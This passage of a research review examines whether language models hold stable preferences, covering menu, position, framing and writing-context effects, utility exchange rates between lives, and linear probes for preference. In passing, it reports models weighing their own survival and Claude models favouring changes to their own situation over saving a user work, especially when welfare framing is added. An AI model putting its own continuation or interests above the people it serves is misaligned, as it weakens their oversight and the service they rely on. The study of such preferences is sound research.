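These results concern how a system scores options that it sees together. They are not direct evidence about Jev's preferences, because its task has correct answers. A customer's message means the same thing whichever labels are on the list, and Jev's probabilities are closer to confidence than to desire. But a language model that chooses between a car and $3,000 also reads both options before answering, so adding a yacht could change its odds in the same way even if it has a stable ranking of all three.

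They also show a risk in measuring preferences one outcome at a time. Separate ratings would largely avoid menu effects, but Jev's separate answers, though more stable, were less accurate. Preferences have no answer key, so we can't check whether the ratings or the direct choices are closer to what the policy has learned. If the two methods rank outcomes differently, stability alone is not a good reason to trust the ratings.

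Menu effects do appear on questions without correct answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked language models questions from the World Values Survey, including "How important is family in your life?" In its example, a model assigns 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had almost no probability, changes these figures to 75% and 15%, and the log-odds between the two answers fall from about 2.5 to 1.6.

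Removing the bottom answer from a scale changes what the next one means, since "not very important" must now cover every lower opinion. That could explain why "not very important" gains the little probability the removed answer had, but not why "very important" loses nine points. The example violates regularity because putting the unpopular answer back raises the probability of "very important".

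New options can also change a model's choices because they are better. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) expanded two-option moral dilemmas with a compromise and a reframed alternative. The share of choices that favoured particular values moved by up to about 8 percentage points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a fixed ranking would also switch to a compromise it ranked higher, so this shift isn't evidence of unstable preferences. To find a menu effect, we would need to know whether the odds between the original two options changed.

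### Longer menus

The shifts in Jev's odds grew steadily as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the menu. They kept the two original labels at the top of the list and filled the rest with labels from unrelated fields:

| Options in the menu | Typical shift in log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 85.2% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 84.7% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 81.4% |

A shift of 1 in log-odds would move a probability of 70% to about 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. Accuracy fell much less because most messages had a clear answer. When the added labels came mainly from the same set as the original two, the shift at 255 options was smaller, at 0.80.

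Position can also have a larger effect in longer menus. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight language models between 5 and 160 options, one of which was correct. As the menu grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly picked options near the start of the list. They still favored early options when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers does not explain the bias.

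In one experiment, Lin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of options without the correct answer and identified the wrong option it favoured. They then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later it appeared, the more often the model still chose that wrong option. Lengthening the prompt alone did not reproduce the full decline in accuracy. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged on one task and lowered it by at most 8.5 points on another.

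Shopping agents may show the same bias when they choose from a page of products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a benchmark in which agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

Jev is sensitive to order in longer menus too, though it showed almost no lean towards the first option in most of Rajput and colleagues' two-option questions. Song and colleagues gave two versions of Jev 1,700 difficult exam questions with between 4 and 32 options. Reversing the order of the options changed 409 of Jev 1.14's answers, or 24%, compared with 10% for GPT-6.1-sol. Jev's correct answers rose by only seven because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Its choices changed more often on questions with 32 options than on those with four, but the questions were different, so menu length may not be the only cause.

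This position bias can look like a menu effect. An outcome that wins in a list of five may lose in a list of 160 because it comes near the end, even if the policy's ranking has not changed. Lin and colleagues raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 160 options by combining answers from several shuffled lists. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners worked about as well. Shuffling is safer for studying preferences, though. If the choice between two outcomes depends on what else is in their group, the way the researcher divides the list can decide which outcome wins.

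## Rewording questions about lives saved and lost

Rewording a question leaves the menu unchanged if the new words describe the same outcomes. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and the reader must choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, while under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

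On the usual reading, the certain programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead in both versions. Yet 72% of participants chose it when the problem described lives saved (gain wording), and only 22% chose it when the problem described deaths (loss wording).

### Jev's choices and its probabilities

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave the problem to Jev, which returns a probability for each option. They collected 250 responses for each combination of wording and listing order. Jev chose the certain programme all 500 times under gain wording and 485 of 500 times under loss wording. All 15 exceptions occurred when the gamble was listed first.

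Jev's choices are much less sensitive to the wording than people's are, but loss wording raised the mean probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points. Imperatrice and colleagues also wrote an edited scenario with the same structure, in which loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. The probabilities and log-odds below are approximations calculated from the confidence scores they report.

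| Scenario and wording | Certain option chosen | Probability of the gamble | Log-odds of the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, gain | 500 of 500 | 5% | 2.9 |
| Original, loss | 485 of 500 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Edited, gain | 500 of 500 | 31% | 0.8 |
| Edited, loss | 500 of 500 | 21% | 1.3 |

Jev chooses whichever option has the higher probability, so its choice changes only when the log-odds cross zero. In the original scenario, loss wording lowered the log-odds by about 2.5 from a starting value of 2.9, which was not enough to change the choice. The same shift would have reversed the choice in the edited scenario, where the log-odds started at 0.8.

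Whether the shift matters depends on how someone uses the output. Software that always acts on the most probable option would behave almost identically under both wordings. Software that acts only when an option has a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise asks a person, would act under gain wording and ask under loss wording.

The opposite shifts in the two scenarios count against a fixed bias towards gambling when outcomes are worded as losses. Jev's training data may have included the famous version, which would make its answers to that version unusual. On another classic problem, about whether two things together can be more probable than one of them alone, Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. But with only one edited framing scenario, we can't tell which result is typical.

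### Models that change their choice

Other models reverse their choices outright. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios, in which a disease, a financial loss, a storm or a wildfire threatened 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares. Each scenario appeared in both wordings, with the certain option placed at random. The models answered without reasoning first, and chose the certain option this often:

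| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |

Four of the six models switched from mostly choosing the certain option to mostly choosing the gamble. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without swapping gains and losses, the gap between the gain and loss wordings varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

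These reversals alone do not show that the models lack an ordering. In the disease and storm scenarios, the two options save the same number on average, so a modest bias could determine the choice. A better test would increase the number saved by the certain option in small steps, like the price sweep for the car. A fixed bias would only change the number at which the model switches, whereas a preferential gap would leave a range in which a few more lives do not change its choice.

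Letting a model answer "uncertain" can reveal changes in how strongly it favors an option that a forced choice would hide. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They described the same odds in different ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

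The answer changed between the wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. The share of answers that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. As with Jev, the wording usually changed how strongly a model leaned toward "yes" or "no" without reversing the direction.

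Reasoning models may be less sensitive to wording, but one of the main studies behind that claim changed the outcomes as well as the wording. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their loss versions replaced winnings with losses. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500, while the loss version offered an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500.

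They counted a model as consistent if it reversed its choice, as someone choosing by average payoff would, since the gamble is worth $4,000 on average in the first case and costs $4,000 on average in the second. But a cautious person might take the certain option both times and be scored as inconsistent, despite having a stable attitude to risk.

### General principles and particular cases

Some researchers compare the principles a model endorses (its stated preferences) with its choices in concrete situations (its revealed preferences). In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked models each question in 11 wordings. They then gave the models 124 concrete prompts in which each option matched one of the principles.

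Their main measure is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it chooses in line with it:

deviation = | share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general answers and follows it in 5 of 10 concrete choices, the deviation is |0.50 − 0.82| = 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

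Their second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives extra weight to choices that follow a principle the model rarely endorsed. It was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.70) than for Gemini (0.42), and they conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. That conclusion does not follow, because both measures use only the models' answers.

A more basic problem is that many of the concrete prompts change the facts. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but it would not swerve into two people to save five. Someone who always weighs a death they cause three times as heavily as a death they allow would make the same choices, since 1 × 3 is less than 5 and 2 × 3 is more. Other prompts mention what most people chose, or change the person making the choice from a man to a woman.

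One pair comes close to a pure rewording. It describes a treatment as either saving 100 people or leaving 200 to die, and the alternative is a gamble with 300 lives. But the published averages combine this pair with all the others, so a deviation of 0.37 does not measure how much wording alone changes a model's preferences.

The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on the answer format. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice for each model, once from its general answers and once from its choices in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the general questions neutrally, probably because only its firmer preferences then counted. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could also answer the dilemmas neutrally.

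### How many American lives equal one Japanese life?

Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices to estimate how it trades off lives in different groups. They asked it to compare different numbers of people saved from terminal illness and fitted utilities as they had for the car and other outcomes. For each group, they drew a curve showing how utility rises with the number saved. The curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives in one group that the model values as much as one life in another.

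A critic reran part of the experiment in 2025 with the published code, then repeated it with a prompt that also stated who would die. In shortened form, one question changed like this:

| | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 600 Christians are saved | 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die |
| Option B | 500 Muslims are saved | 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die |

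The exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| Value of one life to GPT-4o | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Under the original prompt, one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives, and one atheist life about 5.9 Christian lives. The reworded prompt reduced these rates to about 1.7 and 1.4.

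The groups stayed in the same order, but the ranking of many outcomes must have changed. At an exchange rate of 6.2, GPT-4o would rather save one Japanese person than three Americans, but at 1.7 it would rather save the three Americans. This is a bigger change than the one in Jev's probabilities, because weakening every preference by the same proportion would leave the exchange rates unchanged.

The critic suspected that the models were reading the original options as two pieces of news, either of which might be true, rather than as a choice about who lives. The suspicion came from a test in which GPT-4o-mini gave a 68% probability to receiving $30 over saving one person's life. When asked to explain, it said the money would benefit it directly, and nothing in its answer indicated that the person would otherwise die. With the reworded prompt, it chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the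 time, whichever option came first.

The $30 result is unreliable. The paper's first author tried the same prompt and found that GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. The critic then reran it and found that the model's probabilities switched between two quite different patterns for identical input.

### A framing effect or two different questions?

In an online reply, the first author confirmed that the original options were not meant to be mutually exclusive. The model was supposed to judge the state of the world that each piece of news implied, relative to an assumed baseline. Options stating that one group lives and the other dies imply different states, so the author would not expect exactly the same utilities.

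The author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and mentioned forthcoming results in which the exchange rates were much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering. On this view, a model still has meaningful utilities, but they depend on how much computation it can use to consider an outcome.

The paper describes the results as the value GPT-4o places on lives in different countries. The critic objected that this is not the same as the value of news. News that someone has recovered from an illness also reveals that the person was ill. Malaria is rare in the United States, for example, so hearing that an American has survived it might suggest an outbreak. The author replied that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so news of it reveals little about a country.

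One fixed set of values could produce both results. Suppose a rescue is worth 10 in either country, but news that someone is terminally ill counts as −2 for a Nigerian and −8 for an American, because it is more surprising about an American. Under the original prompt, the Nigerian's rescue is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the American's 10 − 8 = 2, so the model seems to value a Nigerian life four times as much. Under the reworded prompt, both people are ill whichever option is true, so each option is worth 10 − 2 − 8 = 0 and the two lives count equally.

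In this example the model's ordering of states never changes, so it is better to treat the two prompts as different questions. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o lacks a stable ordering, but good evidence against reading the original rates as the value of one life in terms of another.

The author can't easily avoid both problems. In the same discussion, the author argued that one version of the original prompt already made it clear that only one group would be saved, because it described the people as those "who would otherwise die". If GPT-4o understood the prompt that way, the rewording added no new facts, and the change in the model's exchange rates was a framing effect large enough to reverse its ranking of outcomes.

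### Testing whether two wordings are equivalent

Two wordings of a question are equivalent for a policy if each option describes the same facts in both and the policy infers the same facts from both. Human reviewers can check the first condition. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had two people confirm that each pair of prompts had matching probabilities, the same consequences and no extra hints about how serious the outcome was.

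However, reviewers can't tell what a model infers from these wordings. "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. A reader who takes it to mean at least 200, and takes "400 people die" to mean at least 400, can sensibly choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their two wordings of the disease problem may not read as exactly equivalent.

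An experimenter could test for this in three steps:

1. In separate conversations, ask the policy factual questions about each option, such as how many people will die under the certain programme. The answers should be the same under both wordings.
2. Add the missing facts to both wordings, so that one reads "200 people live and 400 die" and the other "400 people die and 200 live". Then ask for the choice again.
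3. If the policy's factual answers differed in the first step, write out each possible reading in full and see which one reproduces its original choices.

If the factual answers match but the choices differ, the difference is a framing effect. The second step alone can't establish this, because mentioning both the people who live and the people who die might remove a framing effect as well as a misunderstanding.

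Researchers have already tried something like the second step. When Zhang and colleagues restated the probabilities in a standard form, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in a smaller test. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards with more information about the options, and some cards restated the outcomes in other words. With four cards, the gap between gain and loss wording fell from 62 to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which could explain GPT-4.1's improvement. GPT-4o-mini's result is harder to attribute to missing facts.

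For the exchange rates, the third step would need at least two more prompts. One would state that the group not saved was never ill, and the other that it is ill but its fate is unknown. If either prompt gives a rate near 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, GPT-4o probably read the original question that way, and a single ordering could explain all its answers. If both give rates near 1.7, like the prompt that states who dies, differences in the facts are unlikely to explain the original rate, and the wording itself probably changed the ranking.

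## The same choice inside a news article, a forum post or an essay

In everyday use, models often make choices while doing other work. A model writing a travel article, for example, may have to favour one country even if the user never asks which it prefers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether models make the same choices in different writing tasks in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models and found that the task affected the choices much more than paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature did.

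### A writing task around an unchanged question

Each prompt offered two options, which stayed the same across five versions. The plain version contained only the question. The other four began with a task, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and followed the options with an instruction to carry out the task and state a choice. The tasks were to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script.

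The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could write up to 768 tokens, or several paragraphs, before answering. The instructions required them to pick a winner, with no ties or refusals, and they saw every pair in both orders.

Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks because, unlike personas, they don't require the model to be someone else. The vlog task comes closest to a persona, since the model writes a first-person script for the user to deliver.

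### Which country has better vibes?

The first study, by Trhlik and colleagues, follows an audit in which Francisco Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini systematically favoured countries and cities in the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions are matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two, about democracy and life expectancy, have measurable answers. For every question and context, each model compared all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order.

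Five contexts make ten pairs, so with six questions and five models there are 300 comparisons. For each, the researchers tested whether the winners differed between the two contexts, using only choices that held in both listing orders. The difference was statistically significant in 111 of the 300, or 37%. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 15 significant differences.

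They also paraphrased the instructions and varied the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The temperature result is what chance would produce. The paraphrasing result is only weak evidence of an effect, because three or more significant results out of 30 would occur by chance nearly one time in five. But in a finer test of each country's rank, corrected for the number of comparisons, paraphrasing changed 8.9% of ranks and context changed 35.6%.

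The number of significant shifts was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60) and lowest for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60), and Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability. But Sonnet also gave the same answer in both orders in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for Llama. This consistency makes a shift of the same size easier to detect, so the higher count doesn't show that Sonnet's preferences moved further.

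The shifts also had a consistent direction. The next table shows the average rank of the Global South countries minus that of the Global North countries, for Llama 3.3 70B on the four questions of taste. A difference of 0 means the two groups rank equally well on average, and 7.5 means every northern country ranks above every southern one.

| Context | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
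| Plain prompt | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Compared with its own average, each of the five models moved towards the Global South in the vlog and towards the Global North in the plain prompt. If the shifts were random, all five would move the same way in the vlog only one time in 16. The vlog's effect also recurred in Llama with new wording, at other temperatures and without written reasoning, which random error gives no reason to expect.

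For some pairs of countries, the preferred country changed with the type of text. Across all six questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose the United States over Australia about two-thirds of the time in school essays, but chose Australia more than 70% of the time in vlogs.

### Ranking fifty outcomes

The second study repeats Mazeika and colleagues' utility experiment on a smaller scale. Its 50 outcomes concern money, human lives, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. In each context, every model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate utility scale.

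The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. With 50 outcomes, this means an outcome typically moves about four places between two contexts, compared with about 20 between two unrelated rankings. This is good evidence that the models have some ordering. Fitting a scale produces a ranking even from disordered choices, but it wouldn't make five separate scales agree.

Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because the outcomes range from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. But on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs, and 21.9% of those comparisons were significant.

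The rankings were less stable among similar outcomes. One group of 14 outcomes consists of preventing one death, or adding one healthy year of life, in each of seven world regions. Within this group, the correlation between the two contexts whose rankings differed most averaged 0.71 across the models, compared with 0.92 for world events; for Qwen, it fell to 0.42. Mistral's correlation for self-preservation fell to 0.40, but that group has only four outcomes, so one outcome moving two places could explain this.

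The most striking example came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In school essays, it ranked the outcome that an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification" above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts. Small differences in value could explain some of these reversals, but a change only in the strength of Sonnet's preferences would not have produced them.

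Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This multiple ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Sonnet.

These ratios are weaker evidence than the changes in rank. Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest exaggerates any noise, and the paraphrasing and temperature checks covered only the country study. The ratios also depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at the outcome "no change". For example, two outcomes with utilities of 1.2 and 0.2 have a ratio of 6. If the utility of "no change" falls by 1 in another context, theirs rise to 2.2 and 1.2 relative to it, and the ratio drops below 2 although the difference between the two outcomes has not changed. Something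 similar may have happened with Mistral, which ranked "no change" much lower in Reddit posts.

If the models' broad ranking stays the same across contexts but the details change, the models could have a different ordering for each context, all agreeing on the largest differences, or one ordering with gaps that the context fills. A sweep like the one for the car could show which explanation fits Sonnet. An experimenter would raise the number of deaths prevented in each context and check whether Sonnet switches at a definite number or whether extra lives make no difference over a range.

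### The plain prompt is also a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue that the plain prompt used in most experiments on models' preferences is one context among others. On this view, results from the plain prompt should not be treated as the model's real preferences, or results from other contexts as distortions of them. Outcomes moved by an average of 3.0 places between Reddit and the other contexts, 2.7 between the plain prompt and the others, and about 2.3 for each of the remaining three contexts.

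The models' reasoning also had a distinct style under the plain prompt. It was about as formal as in news articles and school essays, but it contained more hedges such as "perhaps" than in any other context. Trhlik and colleagues say the plain prompt is often an outlier, which may overstate a difference of 2.7 against 2.3. Still, the numbers give no reason to treat it as a neutral midpoint.

Counterbalancing removes a position bias because two options have only two orders, and an experimenter can try both. Averaging over contexts does not remove the effect of context in the same way, because there is no complete list of contexts and the average would depend on how many forum posts and school essays the experimenter included.

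### A change of preference or a guess about the audience?

A model writing a vlog may choose Brazil because its preferences have changed, or because it predicts that the presenter or viewers would like Brazil. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate these explanations, but point out that choices depend on context either way. That is enough for someone who wants to know how a model will behave when it writes vlogs. But a policy with one fixed ranking could also give different answers across contexts because it predicts the tastes of different authors.

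*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes two influential versions of the idea that models predict authors. Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the people who wrote their training text, so a prompt conditions the model on a particular kind of author. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation is best understood as playing a role that the prompt specifies.

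Models can set aside their own default choices to predict someone else's. In *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026), one model picked joke cards for another model to judge, from hands designed so that the two would prefer different cards. By default, the player almost never picked the judge's favourite. When it had to predict the judge's choice, it moved partly away from its own, and it did better when it could read the judge's written reasoning. The player was told to think about the judge, whereas a model writing a Reddit post would have to do something similar without being told to.

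Some of Sonnet's choices look more like imitation of an author than a new set of values. In Reddit posts, it ranked owing money and a crash in the US housing market higher than it did elsewhere. A forum user who can't afford a home might welcome a crash, though this reading is speculative. The explanation also fits an earlier check by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that utilities stayed fairly stable when unrelated text came before the question, because unrelated text doesn't change the likely author or audience of the answer.

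Models can show the effect without writing out an argument. When Trhlik and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B answer the country questions immediately, the number of significant shifts rose from 22 to 41 of 60, partly because its answers became more consistent. Removing the reasoning weakened the effect on Qwen's utilities, and the share of significant rank changes fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. But the prompt still named the writing task in these versions, so the models could have guessed what its audience would want.

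A better test would keep the writing task but offer a choice that doesn't affect the text. For example, a model could write a vlog about travel and then decide which of two charities receives a donation that the vlog will never mention. In a separate conversation, it could predict which charity a typical vlogger would choose. If writing the vlog still changed the model's own decision, the needs of the script could not explain the change. The model might still be playing the vlogger, however, and its choices alone may not show whether it is. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looks inside the network for a signal that tracks preferences as the persona changes.

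### Who is asking, and how

Anthropic found a similar contrast between rewording a question and changing its context. In one test from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600, and these choices gave each task a rating. Anthropic repeated the test with five other framings, such as a casual paraphrase and a version in which other agents would complete the leftover tasks. The ratings from all but one of the framings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89.

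The exception was a prompt that told the model to complete whichever task seemed most helpful. Ratings from this prompt had a correlation of only 0.48 with ratings of which tasks the model preferred. This low correlation is not evidence that the model's preferences are unstable, because a person can also prefer one task and think another is more helpful.

The identity of the person asking had a larger effect in a second test. Anthropic offered models a choice between a change to their own situation that Mythos Preview had suggested in interviews, such as better protection from manipulation, and a scenario in which the model saves a user a few hours of work. Some prompts began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Others added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The models chose the change to their own situation this often:

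| Model | No mention of the team | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The card reports the last two figures for Mythos Preview inconsistently, swapping them in one passage. This report uses the order that matches the pattern in the other two models.

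When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. Mentioning the welfare team moved its choices by 24 percentage points. As with the writing tasks, small changes of form mattered less than changing the apparent situation. The ranking of the models also stayed the same under every framing, so the results reflect differences between the models as well as the prompt.

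Again, the model's choice may have shifted without a change in its preferences. The model could infer that the welfare team hopes to hear about its welfare, or that an answer to this team is more likely to lead to real changes. The second inference would change the expected outcome of the choice, so even a policy with a fixed ranking of outcomes could choose differently.

Claude Mythos 5, a later model, seems to show some of the same sensitivity. In *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi describes its answers in automated welfare interviews as reasonably robust to framing, but less so than Claude Opus 4.8's.

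The card for Mythos Preview also summarizes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which compared the tasks the model said it preferred with those it chose to perform. Among harmless tasks, its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic's own test found that the model favoured difficult tasks, so the result may depend on the set of tasks or on how the researchers offered them.

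### When a preferred outcome is at stake

A model whose ranking of outcomes guides its behaviour in general might work harder when success leads to an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals or adopting particular policies. These utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices.

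The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. According to the prompt, the work was for a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Each comparison used two versions of the same prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which piece of work was better.

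Across 8,400 comparisons, the work with the preferred outcome at stake won 51.2% of the time once ties were excluded, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
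| Told to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better than their default when instructed to make an effort, so a ceiling on quality does not explain the first result. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

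The effect of the harmful outcomes may mean that a very bad outcome can reduce a model's effort even though a very good one does not increase it. In three of the four groups of outcomes in the main test, both versions of the prompt promised to save lives, so even the less preferred outcome was good. The harmful outcomes were not part of the fitted rankings, but they would probably come near the bottom. Their effect could also be a product of safety training, because Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers were likely to have trained the models to avoid.

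They conclude that the preferences researchers measure with forced choices do not act as incentives. The experiment supports this for the quality of written work in the models tested, which did not include the most capable ones. It does not show that the models lack a preference ordering. Developers train assistants to serve many users well whatever the stakes, and a policy could learn to do that and still rank every outcome when asked to choose.

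Preferences can also differ between direct questions and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality. The weights on the partner's payoff and the environment were higher when the models answered one-off questions than when they played strategic games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings.

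Other behaviour does follow the measured preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising a donor is much more like choosing between two outcomes than writing a better essay is, so a model's ranking from forced choices is more likely to show up in its donation advice.

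## A preference signal inside the network that changes with persona

If a policy has one preference ordering but expresses it badly, the network may hold a stable value for each outcome even when its answers change. Researchers can look for these values in the model's activations, the numbers computed at each layer as the network processes each token. If the answer reverses but the values stay the same, noise or bias probably entered between the value and the answer. If the values change too, the context probably affected the preference itself.

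In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg and three colleagues (2026) searched for these values in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They found a signal that predicts which tasks a model will choose, but it changes when the model plays a different character.

### How a linear probe reads a preference

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs, and fitted a utility to each task by the method that Mazeika and colleagues used. They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, each layer produces a list of 5,376 numbers at that point, h₁ to h₅₃₇₆. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

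predicted utility = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₃₇₆h₅₃₇₆ + b

Training finds the weights and the constant b that best predict the fitted utilities, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not just memorize the training tasks. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted utility.

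On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Listing order can't affect these predictions, because the probe reads one task at a time. An earlier report on the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, stresses that the pairs are used only to measure the preferences that the probe learns to predict.

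A probe could do well just by recognizing the type of task. Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks, so a probe that detected mathematics would predict some of its choices without measuring any preference. In the earlier report, however, the correlation for Gemma fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 when the probe predicted utilities for a topic missing from its training data.

Another test changed the preference and kept the task the same. Gilg and colleagues gave the model ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence. For example, that sentence might call TED talks on AI fascinating or painfully dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50. A probe that only detected types of task would not have done this.

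### Steering a choice

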